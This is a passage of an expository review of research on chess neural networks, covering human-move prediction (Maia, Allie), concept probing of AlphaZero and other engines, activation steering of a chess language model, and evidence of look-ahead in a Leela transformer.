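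### Why engines predict people poorly

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, the paper that introduced the Maia networks, first tested existing engines on Lichess games. It used nine test sets of 10,000 games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Stockfish chose the same move as the player 33 to 41% of the time, depending on how deeply it searched.

Chess sites often create weaker opponents by limiting an engine's search depth. This makes Stockfish lose more games without making its mistakes more human. Every version of Stockfish matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones, and the deeper searches predicted moves best for players at almost every level. Partly trained versions of Leela had a similar problem. One matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100 or 1900.

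Maia uses an AlphaZero-style convolutional network but is trained on human games. It consists of nine networks, each trained on 12 million games from one rating band. Each network predicted moves most accurately for players at or just above its own band, with peak accuracy ranging from 50.8% for the 1100 network to 52.9% for the 1900 network. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, which matched the best result for any engine.

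Maia predicts moves with its policy alone, without search. Adding a search of ten simulations lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because the search tends to select moves that work even when people wouldn't notice them.

### One network for all ratings

Because the nine networks learned separately, their predictions can be erratic. They may predict that players rated 1300 will find a move, that players rated 1400 will miss it, and that players rated 1500 will find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network that receives both players' ratings. The network has a learned vector for each of 11 rating categories. These vectors adjust the queries in its attention layers, so the ratings affect which features of the position it combines.

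Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose steadily with the rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the separate networks. Changing the player's rating changed Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%.

Maia-2 puts everyone rated 2000 or more in one category. Maia-3, the Chessformer that Monroe and colleagues trained on human games, instead places all ratings on a line between two learned vectors. For a player rated k, the input is:

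e(k) = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

A rating of 1500 gives γ = 0.7, so the input is 70% of the weak vector and 30% of the strong one. At 1600, the shares are 68% and 32%. Nearby ratings therefore have similar inputs, and the network can apply what it learns about one rating to those near it. It receives both players' vectors along with the contents of each square.

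This formula came from Allie, a network that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) describe in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Allie processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text, and never receives the board itself. It also predicts the result, when a player will resign, and how long the player will think. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones.

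### Results on one test set

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues compiled a test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. They left out the first five moves by each player, which people often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. Monroe and colleagues compared all the main networks on it:

| Network | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
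| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

The margin of error is about 0.1 points, so chance doesn't explain the differences between generations, but better designs don't account for all of them. Maia-2 learned from rapid games, which are slower than blitz, while Allie and Maia-3 learned from blitz. The test set also has roughly equal numbers of games at each level, including levels well above 2000, where the original Maia had no training games.

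Maia-3 improves most on the searchless version of Allie when predicting the strongest players' moves, by up to 5 points. For weaker players, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so a better network has little left to learn. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves takes more chess skill.

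Search improved Allie's predictions only for players rated 2300 and above. Allie runs more simulations when it predicts that a person would think longer, averaging 50 per move. Search may have helped here because these players were stronger than those in Maia's tests, which stopped at 1900. That difference doesn't explain why search hurt Allie's predictions for weaker players so little.

Search made a much larger difference in actual games. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had versions of Allie and Maia play 7,483 blitz games against people, with each program set to its opponent's level. The last two columns show how strongly each program performed against players at two levels:

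| Program | Average rating error | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, without search | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, same search for every move | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, search based on thinking time | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie was well matched with weak players but more than 350 rating points too weak for the strongest. Search raised its overall accuracy in predicting moves by only 0.2 percentage points but closed that gap, presumably by preventing a few serious blunders.

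### Why earlier positions help

Apart from draws by repetition, finding the best move depends only on the board, castling rights, any en passant capture and a move counter. Tang and colleagues therefore gave Maia-2 only the current position and called the effects of history "anecdotally small".

Tests by others contradict this. The first Maia paper had already reported a gain of 3 points from adding the previous 12 plies, though Monroe and colleagues list Maia as having no history. With the smallest Maia-3, accuracy rose from 54.0% with no earlier positions to 55.4% with seven, and using 31 brought no further gain.

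Past moves help predict the next one because players follow plans. Two people can reach the same position by different routes and intend different things, and a player who has just moved a rook to an open file often has its next move in mind. Past moves also indicate how well someone is playing. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, sorted games into seven skill groups from the moves alone, without modelling the board. They picked the right group from the first 16 plies 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. This fits Monroe and colleagues' finding that history helps most with low-rated players, whose moves are otherwise the hardest to predict.

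Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports a larger effect. Adding the last 20 moves to a network's input raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 52.9% on rapid games, and adding the time control and clock times raised it to 55.2%. The first gain may be large partly because the network started out weak, since Maia-2 reached 53.3% on its own test set from the position alone. The clock's effect is harder to attribute to a poor reading of the board, because the time left affects which moves people choose but not which move is best.

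Clark and Storkey objected to giving a network the previous moves as input because doing so can improve its predictions without improving its play. This objection doesn't apply when prediction is the goal.

### Outplaying the players in the training data

A network can play better than the players it learns from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Lichess games between players rated no higher than a set limit. The networks read each game as text and received no ratings. Those trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of about 1500.

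They did so only at a low temperature. Temperature is a number that divides the network's raw move scores before they become probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program plays each move as often as the network predicts people would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

Suppose three players each understand one phase of the game and pick at random in the others. Every position has four legal moves, one of them good. The table shows how often each finds the good move:

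| | Opening | Middlegame | Endgame | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Player 2 | 25% | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Player 3 | 25% | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Network, temperature 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Network, temperature near 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network isn't told whose move it is predicting, so it learns the players' average. In every phase, it gives the good move a probability of 50% and each bad move about 17%. At a temperature of 1, it plays exactly as well as the players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that under these conditions, with every player contributing equally in every position, such a network can never outperform the best of them. A low temperature turns the average into a majority vote, which the good move wins because the errors are spread over three moves.

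The effect fails when most of the players make the same mistake. If two of the three always take a poisoned pawn in some endgame, the network gives that capture a probability of 67%, and at a low temperature it makes the capture every time.

A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were less varied, so there were fewer independent errors to cancel. They did find less variety, but could measure it only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middlegame. Another possible explanation is that 1500 is about the limit for networks of this size trained on text, since none of the three got clearly past it.

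Allie's results support the same conclusion at a higher level of play. When it always played its top move at a setting of 2500, it performed at only 2260 against players rated 2500. A vote can remove scattered blunders, but it can't supply moves that strong players find by calculation and the network fails to predict. *Transcendence* likewise describes the effect as removing errors, not as evidence of new ideas.

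### Changing only the rating

Because the rating is an input, researchers can change it without changing anything else in the network. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, did this with the 23-million-parameter Maia-3, which has eight layers of 16 attention heads. Litman collected positions in which a piece could attack the king and queen at once, a tactic called a fork, with 500 positions each for the pawn, knight, bishop and rook. Litman then removed each head in turn and measured how much the forking move's raw score changed, repeating this at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500.

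The average layer, weighted by these changes, indicates how deep in the network the important heads are. Suppose the changes add up to 3 in layer 2, 1 in layer 6, and 0 in every other layer. The average is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the total for layer 6 grows to 3, the average becomes 4, although layer 2 matters as much as before.

From the lowest rating to the highest, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for the other pieces. It moved deeper at every step, though more than half of the knight's shift came between ratings 700 and 1100. As in the example, one head in layer 2 had a roughly constant effect, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as influential on knight forks.

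Greater confidence in good moves doesn't explain the shift to deeper layers. The heads that affected blunders' scores also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though blunders became less probable at higher ratings. A deeper layer also doesn't necessarily mean calculating further ahead, because the shifts were similar for mates in one, two and three moves.

Litman removed single heads rather than whole layers, so the method can miss heads that do the same job, because one can make up for the loss of another. It also leaves out the parts of each layer that aren't attention. The full experiment used one size of network, although early results for two other sizes agreed.

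### What the target determines

A network set to a low rating may blunder because it fails to detect a threat or because it detects the threat and predicts that the player will ignore it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (*Playing Dumb*, 2026) tested which explanation fits Maia-2. They chose positions where it blundered at the lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher ones. They trained simple classifiers to read 172 facts about the board, such as whether a piece is under threat, from the network's activations. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every setting, so the network still held this information when it blundered.

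They retrained only the output layer, which converts the activations into moves, using a separate copy for each type of fact. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Layers trained only at the highest setting still reached 80.0% in that band, which is evidence that the new layers had not just learned the answers themselves. Most of what the network needed for the better move was therefore present at both settings.

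This applies to facts visible on the board, in positions that Maia-2 can already solve at some setting, but it may not apply to judgement. Tang and colleagues found that Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was easier to read from the same network's activations at higher ratings, while simple facts, such as whether a player could capture the queen, were not.

The training target therefore determines how a network uses the basic facts it detects more than which ones it detects. To predict players at every level, Maia-2 has to detect a threat to the queen, because strong players will respond to it even if beginners don't. This argument doesn't cover the original 1100 Maia, which learned only from players at that level. The closest evidence for such a case comes from the networks in *Transcendence*, which were trained only on weak players' games. Those games still contained enough chess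 knowledge for considerably stronger play.

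## Testing for human chess concepts inside a network

Jiao and colleagues used classifiers called probes to read facts about the board from Maia-2's activations. Training on human games would be expected to teach Maia-2 to detect what people pay attention to. AlphaZero was trained without human games, and in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to test whether it had still learned familiar concepts such as mobility and king safety. One of the researchers, former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, also judged how the program played at several stages of its training.

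### How a probe works

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. The function can be as simple as one that returns 1 if the player to move has two bishops and 0 otherwise, or as complicated as Stockfish's whole evaluation. Because the concept is code, a computer can label as many positions as the experiment needs.

AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 blocks, each with two convolutional layers. Every block ends with 256 numbers for each square, or 16,384 activations in all. The probe tries to predict the concept from these activations, z:

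g(z) = w · z + b

The list w contains one weight per activation, and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe passes the result through a function that turns it into a probability. Training adjusts w and b, but not AlphaZero's own weights, to minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. The value of λ sets how sparse the probe is.

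The score for a numerical concept is

r² = 1 − Σ (c − g)² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. Suppose the concept has values of 0, 1, 2 and 5 in four test positions, and the probe predicts 1, 1, 2 and 4. The squared errors add up to 2. Always guessing the average, 2, would give 14, so r² is 1 − 2/14 = 0.86. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

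The probe is simple because a powerful one could calculate mobility from the raw board by itself, which would reveal nothing about AlphaZero. The input already describes the position completely, so the network can't add any information about a concept. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, so if it predicts mobility badly from the input but well from block 10, the blocks in between have probably done most of the calculation.

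For comparison, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. The untrained network matters as a control because the network turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, and even random combinations of the inputs could give a probe more features to use. They also trained probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept, and these probes scored zero everywhere.

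The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a large archive of human games. After removing duplicates, the researchers sampled 100,000 positions for training and 30,000 for testing. Some yes-or-no concepts are rare, so the smallest training set had about 50,000 positions. The researchers used the same positions throughout, so any change in a probe's score had to come from the network.

Many of the concepts were terms in Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as threats and space. In a longer first version of the paper with the same title, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) list 93 of these, counting separate versions for each side and stage of the game. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins, isolated pawns and whether a player can capture the queen. Stockfish 8 was AlphaZero's opponent in the published matches, and chess writers had already compared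 how the two programs played. Its terms are still a common reference. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of Leela, used them partly to keep its results comparable.

### Where and when the concepts appeared

McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero again for a million steps and saved copies of the network along the way. They fitted a separate probe for each concept, block and saved copy. Most concepts were hard to predict from the input or the untrained network, and many stayed that way until about 32,000 steps. In copies saved after that, probe scores rose quickly over the first ten or so blocks and then levelled off. A second training run gave similar results.

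| Concept | Where probes could predict it | How this changed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten blocks | Very low before 16,000 steps, above 0.75 by 64,000, level from 128,000 |
| The opponent threatens mate in one | Better with every stage of the network | Rose with training |
| Stockfish 8's threats | Fairly low, with a peak in an early block | Rose, then fell in later blocks |
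| Stockfish 8's material score | Best before the last blocks | Fell in later blocks after 100,000 steps |
| Number of pawns on the same colour as the player's bishop | Low everywhere | Stayed low |

The short reach of the convolutions partly explains the gradual rise from block to block. The first blocks can detect a bishop attacking a nearby queen, but not a queen at the other end of the diagonal.

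The falls in later blocks are harder to explain. The network may use threats and material as intermediate results and then discard them, or it may encode them in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Either way, a researcher who probed only the last block would have missed these concepts.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors, about one in 2,000. In 12 of these, the probe predicted a score more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its quiescence search resolves them first. AlphaZero has no quiescence search, so its network needs to detect that a queen is about to be captured. This was the first combination of concept, block and training step the researchers examined, so they did not choose it for its result.

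### From concepts to the evaluation

The probes don't show how a concept relates to AlphaZero's value output. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried to predict that output from the concepts themselves:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a short list of concept values, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. At first, c contained only the differences between the two sides in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By 128,000 training steps, the weights had come close to the piece values in chess books. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) quote values that DeepMind derived from AlphaZero in a similar way in 2020. With a pawn worth 1, a knight was worth 3.05, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5, all slightly above Shannon's weights.

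They then used six of Stockfish's terms, scaled so that their weights were comparable. Material and space were the first to have a detectable effect, at 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility had one only after 8,000 steps, and their effects grew substantially from 32,000. The weight for imbalance, Stockfish's adjustment for combinations such as two bishops, ended up near zero. Probes could predict imbalance from early blocks but not from the last, which fits with the value output depending little on it.

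People learn chess in roughly the same order, with material before subtler ideas. The order may also reflect how much each concept matters. Being a queen ahead decides most games between weak players, but a safe king helps only a player who doesn't give pieces away. Early self-play would therefore contain a much clearer signal about material.

### A sudden change in the openings

AlphaZero's choice of opening moves changed over the same period. For the first 25,000 training steps, its policy gave all 20 first moves roughly equal probability. It then adopted the king's pawn opening, 1. e4, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of Black's four standard replies to 1. e4 (the pawn moves c5, c6, e5 and e6) rose from 20% to 80%.

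McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had by then learned enough about material and mobility to recognise a good opening. Their evidence is the timing, and the exact training steps depend on settings such as how often a new network takes over the self-play games. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) describes a study of Hex, another board game, in which an AlphaZero-style program's search could apply a concept correctly in test positions before probes could detect it in the network. This is the order one would expect if the network picks up concepts by learning to predict its own search.

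Human opening play developed in the opposite direction. McGrath and colleagues measured variety as entropy, which is highest when all moves are equally likely. The last column converts it to the number of equally likely moves that would give the same entropy:

| First moves | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps | 2.86 | 7.3 |
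| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top players, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

People overwhelmingly preferred 1. e4 at first and gradually accepted alternatives, while AlphaZero started by trying every first move and then narrowed its choice. The comparison is uneven because the human record before 1800 consists of 135 games, mostly by players who already knew the game well and could copy each other. AlphaZero's record includes its time as a complete beginner, and its self-play has added randomness that keeps its choices varied.

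AlphaZero's opening preferences also depended on chance. In the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies that experts now consider about equally good, the pawn move a6 and the Berlin Defence. In two of four training runs, AlphaZero gave the Berlin a probability of about 90% and a6 less than 5%. In the other two, it gave a6 more than 85% and the Berlin less than 8%. Concepts developed much more consistently from run to run than these opening choices.

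### Kramnik's assessment

Before seeing any of these results, Kramnik studied games between saved versions of AlphaZero, with 100 games for each pair:

| Versions (training steps) | Result for the later version | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | Won all 100 | The earlier version misjudged material in complex positions and lost it in exchanges |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | 79 wins, 20 draws, 1 loss | The later version better understood king safety and long-term sacrifices |
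| 64,000 and 128,000 | 52 wins, 20 draws, 8 losses as printed, which adds up to only 80 | The later version could tell which attacks would succeed |

This is one person's opinion, but it is useful because it is based on the moves AlphaZero played rather than on Stockfish's formulas. It also matches the order in which the concepts began to predict the value output.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero had learned tactics before positional play. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had the versions play 1,000 games from ten tactical openings and 1,000 from ten quiet ones. The 128,000-step version was 152 Elo points stronger than the 64,000-step version in the tactical openings and 123 points stronger in the quiet ones. This only weakly supports Kramnik's view, because the quiet openings produced far more draws (58% against 34%), which shrink rating differences.

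### When a probe fails

A probe can score low on the raw input even when the concept is simple to calculate from it. The difference in material is a weighted count of the pieces, so a linear formula can calculate it exactly from AlphaZero's input. Yet McGrath and colleagues' probes could predict it only from the trained network. The exact formula needs about 600 nonzero weights, one for almost every combination of piece and square, and the penalty on weights used in training the probes discourages so many. Pawn concepts were often among those the probes failed to predict, perhaps for the same reason, since pawns are the most numerous pieces.

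A probe can also fail because the network measures the same thing differently. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, studied Stockfish 14.1, which still had its hand-written evaluation alongside the neural network. They scored 100,000 positions with both and tried to reproduce each set of scores with a weighted sum of the hand-written terms. The sum explained less than half of the variation in the neural network's scores.

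To divide the credit among the terms, they used Shapley values. A term's Shapley value is the average increase in r² from adding it to every possible combination of the other terms. These are the results for six of the 13 terms:

| Term | Neural network | Hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (scales down the score in endings that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
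| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |

Shapley values should add up to the total r². Over all 13 terms, they add up to 1.00 for the hand-written evaluation, as they must, but to 0.75 for the network. A total of 0.75 is inconsistent with the terms explaining less than half of the variation, so the size of the overall disagreement is uncertain.

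The difference in king safety is large either way. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations favoured different sides and found the network's evaluation more realistic. The hand-written function often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. The network also scored forks, mating attacks and advancing pawns better. They selected these positions for disagreement and judged them by eye, but the network's large lead in matches supports their conclusion. A low score for king safety can therefore mean that the network measures it better than the formula does, rather than that it ignores the king. The same may be true of threats in AlphaZero's later blocks.

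Information can also be present in a form that no linear probe can read. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) trained a network to compress the 768-bit bitmap of a position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. As training went on, the reconstruction showed more reliably whether White had a queen, so the 32 numbers must have encoded this. Of the three kinds of probe they tried, only a small neural network detected the improvement.

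### When a probe succeeds

A high probe score doesn't prove that the network uses the concept, because the probe may be detecting something that usually occurs with it. A probe for "the player can capture the queen", for instance, could rely on activations that respond to any large gain of material. Test positions don't reveal the mistake, because the two occur together there as well. Researchers also can't always change one concept by itself. If a queen is pinned to its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. More powerful probes detect more, but they are also more likely to calculate the concept themselves.

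Pálsson and Björnsson measured how well a probe's accuracy reflects a concept's importance. They chose six concepts, including whether only one player has a queen, whether only one has two bishops, and a deliberately pointless one, whether exactly five pawns stand on dark squares. For each, they did the following:

1. Remove every position with the concept from Stockfish's training data.
2. Train a network on the rest.
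3. Play it against a network trained on all the positions. The loss in Elo is the concept's importance.
4. Compare this loss with how accurately probes detect the concept in the ordinary network.

Pálsson's thesis gives the correlations between importance and three measures based on the probes:

| Kind of probe | Accuracy in the ordinary network | Gain over an untrained network | Gain over a network trained without the concept |
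|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Small neural network | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Probe accuracy alone was a mediocre guide to a concept's importance, and Pálsson and Björnsson call the usual practice of reading importance from linear probes "somewhat unreliable". Subtracting the accuracy in an untrained network, one of McGrath and colleagues' controls, didn't help. The best measure requires training a new network for every concept, which is feasible for Stockfish's small networks but would take an enormous amount of computation for AlphaZero. With only six concepts, all these correlations are rough, and a correlation of 0.69 could easily arise by chance.

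### Changing the board inside a language model

A more direct way to test whether a network uses what a probe reads is to change the activations and see whether its moves change to match. Karvonen (2024) did this in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, using a small language model with 50 million parameters. The model was trained only to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". It never received a board or the rules, yet 99.8% of its moves were legal.

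Karvonen trained a linear probe for each of the 64 squares to predict which piece, if any, stood there. The probes were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for probes trained on a network with random weights. This is stronger evidence of a learned concept than many of AlphaZero's results, because AlphaZero receives the piece locations as input, whereas this network has to work them out from the game's moves. The probes were most accurate about three-quarters of the way through the network's 16 layers.

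The probes' success depended on how the pieces were labeled. According to Karvonen, linear probes at first failed to read the board from a similar model of the game Othello. Other researchers later succeeded by labeling each disc as belonging to the player to move or the opponent, instead of as black or white. Karvonen's probes also labeled pieces relative to the player to move.

To alter the board, Karvonen used the probe's own weights. Let p be the weights that detect, say, a pawn of the player's own on c2. The altered activations are

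x′ = x − αp

where α sets the strength of the change. If the network relies on this part of its activations, it should now choose moves as if the pawn were gone, although the text of the game still implies that it is there. Karvonen tried this in 5,000 positions, each time deleting a piece that the network was about to move and then sampling five moves:

| | Legal with the piece removed | Legal on the real board |
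|---|---|---|
| Unaltered network | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| Altered network | 92.0% | 85.4% |

The unaltered network did badly on the imaginary board because it often moved the missing piece. The altered network mostly stopped doing so, and sometimes moved another piece onto the supposedly empty square, which is illegal on the real board. This is good evidence that the network uses its record of the board to choose moves. The change was not perfectly precise, because after Karvonen deleted one pawn, the probes also detected the other pawns less clearly.

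The network had also learned to estimate how good the players were. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a random network. Karvonen averaged the activations from games by strong players, subtracted the average for weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations during play. This raised the network's win rate against Stockfish's lowest level only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting the difference lowered it to 11.9%.

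Adding it had a much greater effect in games that began with 20 random moves, where the win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. One explanation is that random moves resemble weak play, so the network predicts more weak moves. If so, part of its poor play was accurate imitation of weak players rather than a lack of ability.

### Do the concepts carry over to Fischer Random?

Mészáros and colleagues found that a searchless network followed the rules in Fischer Random chess but played worse. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested whether human concepts remain readable inside a network in Fischer Random positions. They probed Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network, using six themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of positions Lai had used to measure Giraffe's progress. For Fischer Random, players rated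 above 2200 labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each theme.

These are the accuracies of the most successful of three kinds of probe, a sparse linear one. Lomasov and colleagues trained it on standard positions in both cases:

| Theme | Standard chess | Fischer Random | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
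| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract concepts, but their table supports a milder reading. Accuracy drops by about 1 to 12 percentage points across the three kinds of probe. The two linear kinds keep most of their margin over the 50% expected from guessing. The third, a small neural network, was much less accurate to begin with and loses most of its margin on five of the six themes. Some of the loss may also come from the probes, which were trained on standard positions and could have learned arrangements of pieces that often accompany a theme there. Training probes only on Fischer Random positions gave still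 lower accuracy for several themes, but 240 positions are very few for fitting a probe to a layer with 1,024 numbers per token.

Accuracy also fell with depth in both standard chess and Fischer Random. It was mostly 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 of the network's 18 and 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues see this as a shift from humanlike to "alien" representations. A simpler explanation is that the network outputs only the chance of winning after a particular move, so its last layers don't need to represent knight outposts separately once earlier layers have factored them in. Some of Stockfish's terms similarly became harder to decode from AlphaZero's later blocks.

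The high accuracy in the early layers is ambiguous too. The main results include no comparison with the raw input or an untrained network, the controls that McGrath and colleagues used. The network has done little processing by layer 2, so the probes may be detecting typical piece arrangements that were already easy to find in the input. Karvonen's method of altering the activations could test whether the network uses these themes. If it does, removing a knight outpost from its activations should change its ratings of the moves that depend on one.

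## Whether a network looks ahead in a single pass

Probes can show that a network represents a knight outpost or a threatened queen, which are facts about the current board. Choosing a good move also depends on what happens next, which a searchless network has to evaluate in a single forward pass. The network may choose a move only from patterns in the current position. For example, it could learn to play knight forks from their shape alone, because they often win material. Or it may represent possible future moves and use them to choose the current one, which researchers call look-ahead. Both methods can lead to the same move, so researchers have to experiment on the network's activations to tell them apart.

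### Puzzles that need a second move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Because the network has one token per square, researchers can change the activations for one square and leave the rest alone.

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The knight move (the key move) gives away a piece and makes sense only because of the rook move (the follow-up).

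Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept those that met three conditions:

- A much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's moves a probability of no more than 10%.
- The large network gave each of these moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the line was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the reply landed on the same square as the key move, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where look-ahead was most likely, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

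### Patching one square at a time

Their main method, activation patching, replaces some of the network's activations with those from another position:

1. Make a small change to the puzzle, such as adding a pawn, so that the key move no longer works.
2. Run the network on the altered position and store its activations.
3. Run it on the original position, but in one layer replace one square's activations with the stored ones.
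4. Measure how much the probability of the key move falls.

An obvious change, such as a pawn that attacks g6, would affect even a network that uses only simple patterns. Jenner and colleagues therefore chose changes that reduced the large network's probability for the key move to below 10% but hardly affected the weak network.

They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the key move. The most important square changed from layer to layer:

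| Layers | Square where patching had the largest effect | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The altered square | h6 |
| Middle | The follow-up's destination | h4 |
| Late | The key move's destination | g6 |

The early results are unsurprising because the two inputs differ only at the altered square, and the late results because the policy output calculates a move's score from its starting square and its destination. The middle layers provide the evidence for look-ahead. In layer 10, patching the follow-up's destination reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, which averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

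Patching therefore shows that the network's choice depends on information stored at h4 that differs between the two positions. It doesn't show that this information represents a planned rook move. The activations might indicate only that a rook on h4 would endanger Black's king, which is already true before anyone moves.

The square where the opponent's reply landed had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the key move landed on a different square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious to matter. It may also be that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the key move look any worse.

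### Cutting one link

If the follow-up influences the key move, information has to get from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 had a much larger effect than the others. In 29.8% of puzzles, this head's largest attention weight was the one that passes information from the follow-up's destination to the key move's destination.

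They set that one weight to zero and left the network's other 1.5 million or so attention weights alone. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the key move fell by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the same head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. But in most puzzles, the log odds fell by less than 1.5 when that one weight was zero, so the network probably has other ways to use the follow-up.

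Another experiment used attention heads that follow the moves of one type of piece. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the follow-up was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from passing information out of the move's destination square, except to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the rook's move, but these heads could no longer compute what the rook would attack next.

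This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, all of which had lines longer than three plies. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect. This is better evidence of look-ahead than patching alone, because the effect depends on which piece will arrive on the square.

### Predicting the follow-up

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the follow-up's destination. It gives every square y a score based on the activations h at that square and at the key move's destination, k:

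score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_k) + c

Training determines U, V and c. Apart from the constant c, the formula has the same form as an attention score. After layer 12, the probe picked the right square in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

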